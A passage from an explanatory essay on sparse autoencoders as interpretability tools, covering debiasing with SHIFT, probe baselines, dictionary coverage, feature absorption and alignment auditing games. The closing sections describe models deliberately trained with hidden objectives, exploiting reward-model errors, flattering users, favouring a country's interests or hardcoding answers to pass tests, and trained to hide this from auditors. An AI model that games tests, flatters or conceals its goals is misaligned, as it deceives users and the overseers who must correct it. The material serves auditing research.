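If switching off a latent lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, then m rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the effect is about 0.4. Testing every latent this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each latent would change m. They averaged the estimates over many biographies and kept the latents with the largest effects, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

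A person then looked at the texts that activate each of these latents and the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and judged whether the latent was related to profession. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents as unrelated, including some that promoted words associated with women when the biography was about a woman. They set the rejected latents to zero whenever the model ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies, using activations from the edited model.

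The table shows the percentage of professions classified correctly on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest score among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ambiguous set | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random latents removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
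| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on the balanced labels, while an ordinary probe trained on the same ambiguous labels as SHIFT scored in the sixties. SHIFT's accuracy at predicting gender fell to roughly 52%, close to guessing. Marks and colleagues also tried the method on individual neurons instead of latents, but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick which neurons to remove, the Pythia classifier reached only 75.5%. So the dictionary contributed something that neither the labels nor the raw activations supplied.

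Like SHIFT, the concept bottleneck in the table needs no gender labels. It gives the classifier only scores for how closely an activation matches each of a set of chosen concepts. Marks knew of no other technique that works under these restrictions. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, whereas a person using SHIFT can notice an unwanted concept while reading the latents, without having suspected it before.

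### When deleting a few words is enough

A much simpler method later proved competitive with SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports the results of deleting pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the ambiguous biographies and training an ordinary linear probe on what remains. On Pythia, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and a worst-group score of 89.2%, no worse than SHIFT with retraining. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe used an earlier layer than SHIFT did. On the same layer as SHIFT, deletion gave 86.5%.

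A second experiment in the post helps explain why deletion works. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT removed from Pythia came from the SAE at the start of the model, where activations still represent single tokens without context. Removing only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and the worst-group score dropped from 76% to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's effect on this model therefore came from latents that respond to particular words. The post attributes this to the data set being too easy and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

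Marks agreed with the criticism but distinguished whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. It did work as intended, since removing the latents stopped the classifier from relying on gender, but it did not beat simpler methods. Marks doubted the possible defense that SHIFT would work in easily imagined cases where word deletion would fail. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it may well fail in those cases too.

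Word deletion does require knowing that gender is the problem, and it works because gender shows up in a short list of English words. No such list exists for the difference between what is true and what a rater believes. But SHIFT may not work well there either, because it depends on a person reading the latents to separate the wanted from the unwanted. Latents for "true" and "people think this is true" would be active on nearly the same texts, and a reader could easily give both the same description.

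The problem may not even arise outside experiments. In reply to Marks's estimate, one commenter asked whether Marks expected to see it in practice. The commenter thought it would not arise if people put serious effort into creating the missing data, since interpretability takes serious effort too. Bias in Bios somewhat supports this view. The ambiguity existed only because the researchers had left out biographies of male nurses and female professors, and anyone who suspected that gender was a factor could have found or written some. The argument is less convincing for questions where people cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. More effort does not produce reliable labels for those questions, because labellers make the same mistakes that the labels are supposed to reveal.

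### A familiar concept that nobody thought of

Peng and colleagues mostly give examples of familiar concepts that nobody had connected with the outcome, such as surprise in headlines. They add that the language model may already represent the concept, so the task is to pick it out from an unmanageable number of possibilities. Their first premise is plainly true in these cases, because the auditor would recognize the answer but cannot supply it.

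Smith and colleagues ran into a case like this while preparing their test of harmful intent. They ranked latents by how well they separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found questions only among the harmless prompts. All the harmful prompts were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking for a question mark instead of detecting harm. Question marks are a familiar concept, but nobody had thought to check for them. The researchers were not sure they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

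This is a real discovery made during a known-concept task. The labels marked only whether a prompt was harmful, yet they helped the researchers find a concept that no one had labelled. Labels for one concept can therefore help to find another, and researchers who use probes can benefit from this too. A probe for harmful intent trained on the uncorrected data would also have picked up the question marks. To find out what a probe has picked up, a researcher can run it over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages with the most extreme scores. Kantamneni and colleagues did this and report that simple baselines matched SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

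The premise that a probe needs its concept in advance is therefore true, but it doesn't rule out using probes for discovery. Training a probe for question marks requires thinking of question marks first. But a researcher can also train a probe for an outcome, such as evasive replies, and then read the highest-scoring passages to look for what predicts it. The drawback, which an SAE may avoid, is that a probe combines everything that predicts the outcome into a single score. If a chatbot turns evasive about medicines, about elections and in very long conversations, the top passages will mix all three or show only the strongest, whereas a good SAE dictionary would list them separately.

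Probes can't be trained without an outcome to predict. An auditor who wants to know whether anything at all is wrong with a model has no known set of evasive replies to compare with normal ones. An SAE can still list the latents that are active on a set of general prompts, though the difficult part is then interpreting the list. Peng and colleagues' argument is most persuasive in this situation.

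### A concept with no human word

A model might also sort the world in a way for which people have no word. The commenter who called the DeepMind test unfair gave the example of harmful intent. The commenter may be right that a model has no latent for harmful intent as people define it, but has one for "schmarmful" intent, which the commenter imagined having a 0.98 correlation with the human concept. The commenter compared this to a general who recruits foreign troops and wants them to fight with honour, when the troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea would help the general predict what they will do, but it would be less useful if the general simply wants them to be honourable in the usual sense.

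On this view, the DeepMind test penalized SAEs for describing the model accurately. The researchers labelled a prompt as harmful whenever the user asked for something harmful, even if a jailbreak had worked and the model had complied. That makes sense for a filter, which should above all catch successful jailbreaks, but a latent that tracked the model's own category would lose points wherever that category differed from the human one. The commenter suggested testing whether the methods can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of the prompt. Failing that test would be more damaging to SAEs.

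Probes could still be used in such a test, however. The labels would come from recording what the model did, so nobody would need a word for the concept. A linear probe could learn from these labels as easily as an SAE probe could, although neither would identify the concept.

Auto-interpretation is badly suited to detecting differences this small, so an SAE user may not find them by reading the latent's description. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 500 are harmful and 500 are schmarmful. A correlation of 0.98 then means that the two labels disagree on just ten prompts, five in each direction, so 495 of the 500 schmarmful prompts are also harmful. If a language model writes a description from 40 schmarmful prompts chosen at random, the chance that all 40 are harmful, and so fit the description "harmful requests", is about 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. To detect the difference reliably, the model would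 need many more examples, or examples chosen because the latent and the human label disagree on them.

Peng and colleagues' definitions leave little room for this case, because they treat a concept as something that ordinary language can describe. A model's private category might still have a long description, such as "harmful requests, except those phrased as fiction", and would then count. If no description fits, their method of reading a latent and checking its description against the data does not apply. They defend SAEs as a way to find unanticipated concepts, and do not claim that SAEs can reveal ideas wholly foreign to people.

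### Other methods that need no name

The remaining premise is that a dictionary doesn't need the concept in advance. This is true, but it is also true of other methods. One of the DeepMind researchers wrote in the discussion that SAEs are best seen as one of several unsupervised techniques, in the same family as clustering, and doubted that they reveal the true directions in which a model represents concepts. The researcher thought SAEs might still help generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but found it unclear whether they did this better than methods that need no access to the model's internals or that avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE.

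Marks largely agreed, and was willing to call SAEs a form of "fancy clustering" that is loosely tied to the model's internal mechanisms. That tie may matter a good deal in an audit. Clustering a set of texts shows what kinds of text it contains, but not which differences between them the model uses. A latent corresponds to part of the model's own activations, so an investigator can switch it off and see what changes, as in SHIFT. This advantage disappears when the investigator is studying the data rather than the model. Smith and colleagues observe that an SAE trained on an entirely different model can be used to find flaws in a data set.

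Clustering can also find behaviours that SAEs then help to explain. In another part of their study, Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages from a large body of text, in some versions by how each passage would change the model's weights in training. This gave them thousands of narrow behaviours that nobody had specified. In one group, the next word continues a sequence, such as "Step 4" after "Step 3". Using SAE latents, the researchers then found that Pythia had two kinds of mechanism for what had looked like one behaviour. Some latents dealt with sequences in general, while others copied from an earlier pattern in the text. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of such groups an open problem, so it is hard to tell how much either method missed.

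Another rival to SAEs uses a language model to propose the concepts, so the auditor does not have to name them. Peng and colleagues mention recent concept-bottleneck systems that do this, but object that the concepts must still be known beforehand, if only to the language model. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor does not need to know the answer and can easily generate a thousand candidate names, have examples written for each and train a thousand probes. However, the list includes only what the language model suggests, while an SAE's list comes from the activations and may include concepts that neither a person nor a language model would suggest. Experiments are needed to show whether SAEs find such concepts often enough to justify training them.

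Any such experiment must compare SAEs with these rivals. Peng and colleagues accept this in practice, since the experiments they cite compare SAEs with language-model prompting, topic models and counts of short phrases. Marks sets a demanding standard in two later posts. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that researchers can show their insights are real by solving a problem, even a toy one, that no one else can solve. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that standard machine-learning methods are better for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. By this standard, success on a discovery task would be weak evidence for SAEs if the answer were obvious to anyone who read the model's replies.

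### Which claim a probe's win counts against

One can accept the argument's conclusion, that we learn little about discovery from a probe's win, and still think the tests were fair, because researchers originally claimed that SAEs would do more than discovery. The exchange on X began when Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, wrote that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something really new. Nanda replied that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising but was a weaker claim than the one the DeepMind team had set out to test, the original hope of a complete, crisp decomposition.

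On this reading, Peng and colleagues defend a smaller claim than the one that drew so many researchers to SAEs. A complete and crisp dictionary would contain the concepts people can name as well as those they can't, so it is reasonable to test it on named concepts. A tool that only turns up useful surprises could have gaps, and might do poorly on any particular concept a tester picks. Nanda accepted that most of the attractive uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus.

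Marks answered that the experiments had not tested the larger claim either. Nanda responded that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

Both have a point, but about different measurements. Whether an SAE probe beats a dense probe is a poor measure of the dictionary's quality, because the dense probe may win even when the dictionary is missing nothing. How closely the best latent matches a concept is more informative. If no latent closely matches a concept that the model clearly represents, the dictionary has either left it out or split it among several latents. Researchers need a probe here only to confirm that the information is there. The result would be more informative for a concept that is hard to break down further than for harmful intent, which may not be a single concept in the model.

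Marks also suggested a fairer way to use SAEs in tests on unfamiliar data. In the DeepMind experiment, the SAE's only benefit was limiting the probe to a few latents, and nobody used the meaning of those latents to decide which to keep. Marks prefers that a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues gained little when they pruned latents in a similar way, but in their case the relevant latent had failed on the altered texts, which pruning could not have fixed.

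Marks then distinguished bad news for SAEs from bad news for interpretability. Poor reconstructions and muddled latents are defects of SAEs in particular. But when an ordinary classifier does a job well enough, the job didn't need interpretability, and a linear probe used only as a classifier is an ordinary classifier. So Marks read the probing results mainly as a sign that interpretability is needed for fewer tasks than its supporters had thought.

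How much anyone should change their mind depends on what they had hoped SAEs would do. Marks came to realize that many researchers had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to make AI safe by accurately listing everything a model computes. Those researchers have good reason to be disappointed. Marks had never relied on that plan, believing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and partial version of it should be useful already. That belief can be tested too, but only on tasks where partial understanding could make a difference, and detecting a concept that already has good labels is not one of them.

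## Whether missing known concepts predicts missing unknown ones

If a dictionary has no latent for medicines, the developer with the evasive chatbot cannot use it to discover that medicines are the trigger. Critics of SAEs can use this to answer the unfairness objection. We can check a dictionary only for concepts that someone has already thought of, but if it lacks many of those, it probably lacks many of the others too. On this view, a known-concept test estimates the dictionary's coverage, meaning the share of the model's concepts for which it has a usable latent. A failure such as the one on harmful intent would then count against SAEs as discovery tools, as long as it came from a missing latent and not just from the strength of the rival probe.

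### Named concepts as a sample

Suppose a tester lists 100 concepts that linear probes can easily read from a model's activations, and finds a usable latent for 70 of them. (The numbers are invented.) The best estimate of coverage is 70%, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found, 0.7, n is the number of concepts tested, 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 78%. If coverage of unanticipated concepts lies in the same range, there is a 22% to 40% chance that an investigator looking for one is using a dictionary that cannot reveal it. Real dictionaries can have gaps of this size. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million latents trained on its activations had latents for only about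 60% of them.

The formula assumes that the 100 concepts are a random draw from everything the model represents. But people list concepts that come to mind and are easy to put into words, and these tend to be common. Suppose the dictionary has latents for 90% of common concepts but only 10% of rare ones. On a list of 75 common and 25 rare concepts, it would score 70% on average. If only a quarter of the unanticipated concepts are common, the dictionary covers just 30% of them, far below the interval. A longer list with the same mix would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 70%.

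This bias makes the coverage argument more useful for criticizing a dictionary than for approving one. A dictionary that lacks many common concepts will probably do worse on rare ones, but a dictionary that has nearly all the common ones may still lack most of the rest.

### Common concepts come first

There is a mathematical reason to expect dictionaries to favour common concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations by adding up directions from a fixed set, with only a few active at once. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which direction i is active. Rank the directions from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of the shares for all directions after the m-th. They prove that a dictionary with m latents recovers every direction for which

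pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder T(m), which lowers the bar and lets in rarer directions. The proof requires a suitable limit on the number of active latents and a dictionary that copies activations almost as well as any of its size could.

The test of the theory used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and the more common directions were more likely to have such matches.

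If this is right, coverage depends on how often a concept occurs in the SAE's training text, not on whether anyone has named it. The question marks that surprised Smith and colleagues are common in ordinary text, so a dictionary should cover them about as well as it covers named concepts of the same frequency. A trigger that occurs in one conversation in a million will probably have no latent. A tester could report coverage separately for common and rare concepts, or withhold the labels for some rare known concepts and see whether a method rediscovers them.

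However, SAEs may fall well short of the theory. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents, on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs reconstructed the activations well enough to capture 71% of their variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most common. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found most of the underlying directions.

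In a second version of the experiment, all the directions were equally common, so differences in rarity could not explain any misses. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of in each one, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of directions in artificial data and how uneven their frequencies were. Existing SAEs generally did well with few directions and fairly even frequencies, but much worse with more directions or less even frequencies. Even with equal frequencies, the average similarity between TopK's latents and the true directions (where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of directions grew from about 3,000 to 12,000. They then replaced the encoder, which computes all the latents in one step, with a procedure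 that searches for the best few latents for each activation separately. This recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 settings. So, at least on artificial data, the rare directions could be recovered, and the SAEs missed them because of how they were trained.

### An artificial model with an answer key

The activations in *SynthSAEBench* are meant to be more realistic. They have 768 dimensions and are built from 16,384 known directions, some of which tend to occur together. About two thirds of the directions form trees, in which a direction can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than a language model has concepts.

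The benchmark's F1 compares each latent with the true direction it matches best, then averages the results over the latents. The best SAE's score of 0.88 therefore measures how well its existing latents match their directions, and it leaves out directions that have no latent. If each latent matches one direction, 4,096 latents can cover at most a quarter of the 16,384 true directions, so an SAE with a perfect F1 could still miss three quarters of the concepts.

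*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 raised this score. Claude repeatedly thought of a change, tested it and wrote up the result, with occasional hints. The F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching supervised probes. One important change came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that Claude found by itself. The changed encoder computes the latents as usual, subtracts their reconstruction from the activation, encodes the remainder, and uses 30% of the result to correct the original latents.

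An SAE trained without labels can detect the concepts it covers as well as a supervised probe, at least on this data. The earlier gap came from the SAE designs rather than the lack of labels. But Claude chose among designs by scoring them against the answer key, which doesn't exist for a real language model. The post's author suspects that some of the gains are specific to this artificial model. In early trials on real language models, the correction step seemed to break the SAE at full strength, and weaker versions made too little difference to separate from noise. The new SAE still has 4,096 latents, so the run did not raise the limit on coverage.

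### Concepts that the model divides differently

Researchers choose which concepts exist in artificial data. In a real model, however, a defender of SAEs can argue that a human concept without its own latent is not necessarily a gap, because the model may not use that concept as a unit. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary. It had no single latent for tokens that start with L, but it had one for capital L and another for lowercase l. A test that counted only single latents would give this dictionary a low score, although an investigator could easily identify the concept from the pair.

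Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) allowed for such combinations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on two image models and compared the latents with human labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. For each labelled concept, they picked the best-matching latent, then looked for a second and third to catch the images that the first had missed. These small groups matched the labels better than single latents did. But on the bird attributes, every SAE design still scored well below linear probes trained on the same image data, so splitting a concept between two or three latents explains only part of the shortfall.

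The SAEs matched the everyday objects notably better than the bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the object list being shorter, with broader and more distinct categories. Coverage estimates can therefore differ considerably between lists of known concepts, so neither figure can safely be applied to concepts on no list. Klotz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot match a concept that nobody has labelled. Some latents matched nothing on the lists, and what they represent is unknown.

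A latent can also match a concept and still unexpectedly miss some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma Scope that seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S but inactive on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. After the researchers removed that latent's component in the "starts with S" direction, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

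The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. To reconstruct an activation that contains both, the SAE can set two latents to 1, which adds 2λ to the loss, or set a single latent that points halfway between the two directions to √2, which adds about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favours the single latent whenever "short" appears, and the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one specific latent clearly dominates.

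Absorption could mislead the developer whose chatbot is evasive. A latent for medicines might not activate on ibuprofen and aspirin because each has its own latent. If users ask about those drugs most, the comparison would show small differences in several narrow latents instead of a large difference in one broad latent, and the developer would have to notice what the narrow latents have in common.

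Larger dictionaries may partly solve this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg looked for a latent that responds to everything beginning with "a". The best one in a dictionary of 512 latents responded to 96% of the cases beginning with "ab", but the best one in a dictionary of 2,048 responded to 24%, because a new latent for "ab" responded to them instead. In the largest dictionaries the general latent recovered. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents was the main cause.

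### How good a latent has to be

The second defence of SAEs, from Peng, Movva and colleagues, is that even a poor latent can suggest a concept to check. An example with invented numbers shows how poor a latent can be and still do this. The developer compares 1,000 evasive replies with 1,000 normal ones. Users had mentioned medicines before 200 of the evasive replies and 20 of the normal ones. A latent that is active on 30% of these messages, and on nothing else, will be active before 60 evasive replies and 6 normal ones. The chance of an irrelevant latent being skewed this far towards evasive replies is less than one in a hundred billion, so this one is easy to pick out from a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

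A latent that catches only 5% of the messages will be active 10 times in that group and once in the other. An irrelevant latent has about a 0.6% chance of a split at least that uneven. If all 16,000 latents were active equally often, about 90 irrelevant ones would look just as promising, and the developer would probably never reach the right one.

The first of these latents is a bad detector, with an F1 of only 0.46, and would fail a known-concept test. Coverage for discovery may therefore be higher than detection scores suggest. A test of that coverage should check whether a latent is good enough to stand out in a comparison like this one, which is much easier than matching a probe.

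Checking each suggestion makes the findings reliable but not complete. Suppose ten concepts make the chatbot evasive. The dictionary has usable latents for seven of them, and the comparison also returns five irrelevant concepts. The developer writes new messages about all twelve and sees how the chatbot responds. Only the seven real triggers pass this check, so every remaining finding is correct, but the other three triggers are missing because they were never on the list.

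If the seven confirmed concepts account for only 700 of the 1,000 evasive replies, the developer can tell that a concept is missing, but not which one. This works only when there is a known outcome to explain. An auditor who asks whether anything at all is wrong with a model has no unexplained replies to count. If that auditor finds nothing, how reassuring the result is depends on the dictionary's coverage.

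### Matches that happen by chance

A coverage estimate can also be too high. A tester who uses labels to search tens of thousands of latents will sometimes find a good match by chance. In the invented example, suppose a dictionary of random directions would also match 50 of the 100 concepts. If the real dictionary produces chance matches at the same rate for the concepts it lacks, its true coverage c satisfies 0.7 = c + 0.5(1 − c), which gives 40% instead of 70%.

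The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* show that the danger is real. The best-performing version constrained each latent's direction to stay close to a random starting point. On probing with one latent per concept, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well automatic descriptions predict a latent's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits facts in the model by changing latents.

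That version is less random than it sounds. The directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, so a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. With the directions completely frozen, editing scores fell to about 0.6 and the copies became much worse. Probing scores barely fell, and at one setting the frozen version matched the trained SAE's 0.70. The known-concept test was therefore among the least effective of these measures at distinguishing a trained dictionary from a random one.

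Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for chance matches. They also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching latents responded to the change. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but beyond a fairly small size their latents responded much less to the edits, which suggests that some of the additional matches were coincidences in the data.

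To check whether SAEBench scores track a dictionary's true quality, Chanin rebuilt three kinds of SAEBench test for the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* and scored 35 SAEs. Probing did reasonably well for single concepts common enough that the dictionary should contain them. With four latents, the rank correlation between probing scores and true quality was 0.76 (1 would mean the same order). For rarer concepts that the dictionary was too small to contain, the correlation was only 0.23, so probing scores for those concepts indicate little about the dictionary's quality.

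Probing also stops being informative once SAEs are fairly good. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the common concepts, although the average similarity between their latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious Correlation Removal, an automated score based on SHIFT, did worse. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents instead of 10, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing latents damages one concept and spares its neighbours, barely correlated with true quality at its usual setting. Chanin recommends against using either score. A developer who used them to pick SAEs could end up with worse coverage without noticing.

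### Training the dictionary again

Coverage also varies between dictionaries trained on the same data, because each training run starts from different random values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in another run about 75% of the time. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. An earlier study that Chanin cites found only about 30% of latents shared between runs, so the rate depends on the set-up.

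The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the copies or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because a rare trigger for bad behaviour would also have little effect on average predictions.

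Training several dictionaries can fill some of the gaps. If a concept has a 25% chance of getting a usable latent in any one run, and the runs are independent, five runs have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of producing at least one. But the auditor then has five dictionaries to read. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the most stable latents from many runs into a single dictionary with no apparent loss in copying, but this discards the unstable latents, where a rare concept is more likely to be.

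Agreement between runs is also useful because measuring it requires no labels or names. In the artificial experiments of Choi and colleagues, methods whose dictionaries agreed more from run to run also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement may therefore indicate a dictionary's quality even for concepts that nobody has thought of. But all the runs are more likely to find common concepts, so two dictionaries can agree closely and still miss the same rare ones.

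## Audits in which the investigator must find a planted behaviour

Even if a dictionary has a latent for the right concept, an auditor still has to pick it out from thousands of others and realise that it matters. An auditing game tests this whole process. One team trains a behaviour into a model. A second team, without being told what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. This is a discovery task for the second team, but its report can be scored because the first team knows the answer.

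Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) as a way to check whether audits work. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether they missed something, but the designers of a game know which behaviour they planted and can check whether the auditors found it.

### One motive behind dozens of quirks

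The model in the game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a hidden motive. The motive concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters and sometimes score them wrongly. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the designers first trained the model on text that included made-up documents about a University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. The designers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

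An investigator who notices that the model adds chocolate to every recipe has found only one symptom of the hidden objective. To succeed, the investigator must find the common cause of the symptoms: the model has learned about errors that reward models make, and it exploits them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found this objective.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and some are much better at it than others. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, therefore replaced human players with an agent, a language model that investigates by itself. The agent could chat with the target model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and when the researchers ran many agents in parallel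 and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were the key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may amount to a complicated form of semantic search. They point out that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with an SAE whose training text left out the documents about the fake study. A latent's description comes from the texts that activate it, so reading the description of a latent that responds to those documents is an indirect way of finding them.

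Plain search did very well in their later experiment. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often tried "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data won less often. They mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to have started. Semantic search is therefore a strong label-free baseline, but only when the investigator has access to the training data and some document in it describes the behaviour.

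The second SAE itself seems to have caused the agents' failure. The target had learned about reward-model bias, but the SAE's training text hardly covered the subject, so no latent represented it clearly. Even great skill in interpreting the latents would not have made up for this.

### Descriptions instead of latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to find the motive without relying on the incriminating documents. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is a short passage of text. It consists of two language models, both initially copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation x and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and computes an approximate copy, x̂. Training adjusts both models to reduce the same copying error as in an SAE. If the description leaves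 out something important about x, the copy will be less accurate, so training pushes the verbalizer to include it. Nobody labels any concepts, but the researchers first had to train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The finished NLAs capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An SAE can identify only the concepts in its dictionary, whereas an NLA can generate any sentence, including false ones. NLA descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Claims about broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

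In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the fake study. Agents with no access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and read that this was a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for their common cause, and it did not reliably raise the win rate in any version of the experiment.

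The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the fake study, while the SAE started without that knowledge. This advantage seems legitimate, since a real auditor could also start from a copy of the model under investigation. The choice of layer is more troubling, because the researchers trained both tools at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific quirks but never the cause. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had no particular reason to choose the layer that worked.

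### Fifty-six models with something to hide

An auditing game with only one planted behaviour cannot show how often a tool helps. AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri et al., has 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third hardcodes the expected answers so that its code passes the tests for an impossible problem.

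The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 made-up documents describing an AI with the behaviour. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. They trained half of each group to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. For the other half, they also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, which worked better.

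The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 settings, with 16 runs per target model in each, so every average covers 896 runs.

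Allowing ten guesses makes the audit easier. An agent that listed ten common worries about AI without looking at the target would succeed on 21% of the models if three of the 14 behaviours were on its list. The extra guesses raise success rates in all the settings, so the differences between settings are more informative than the rates themselves.

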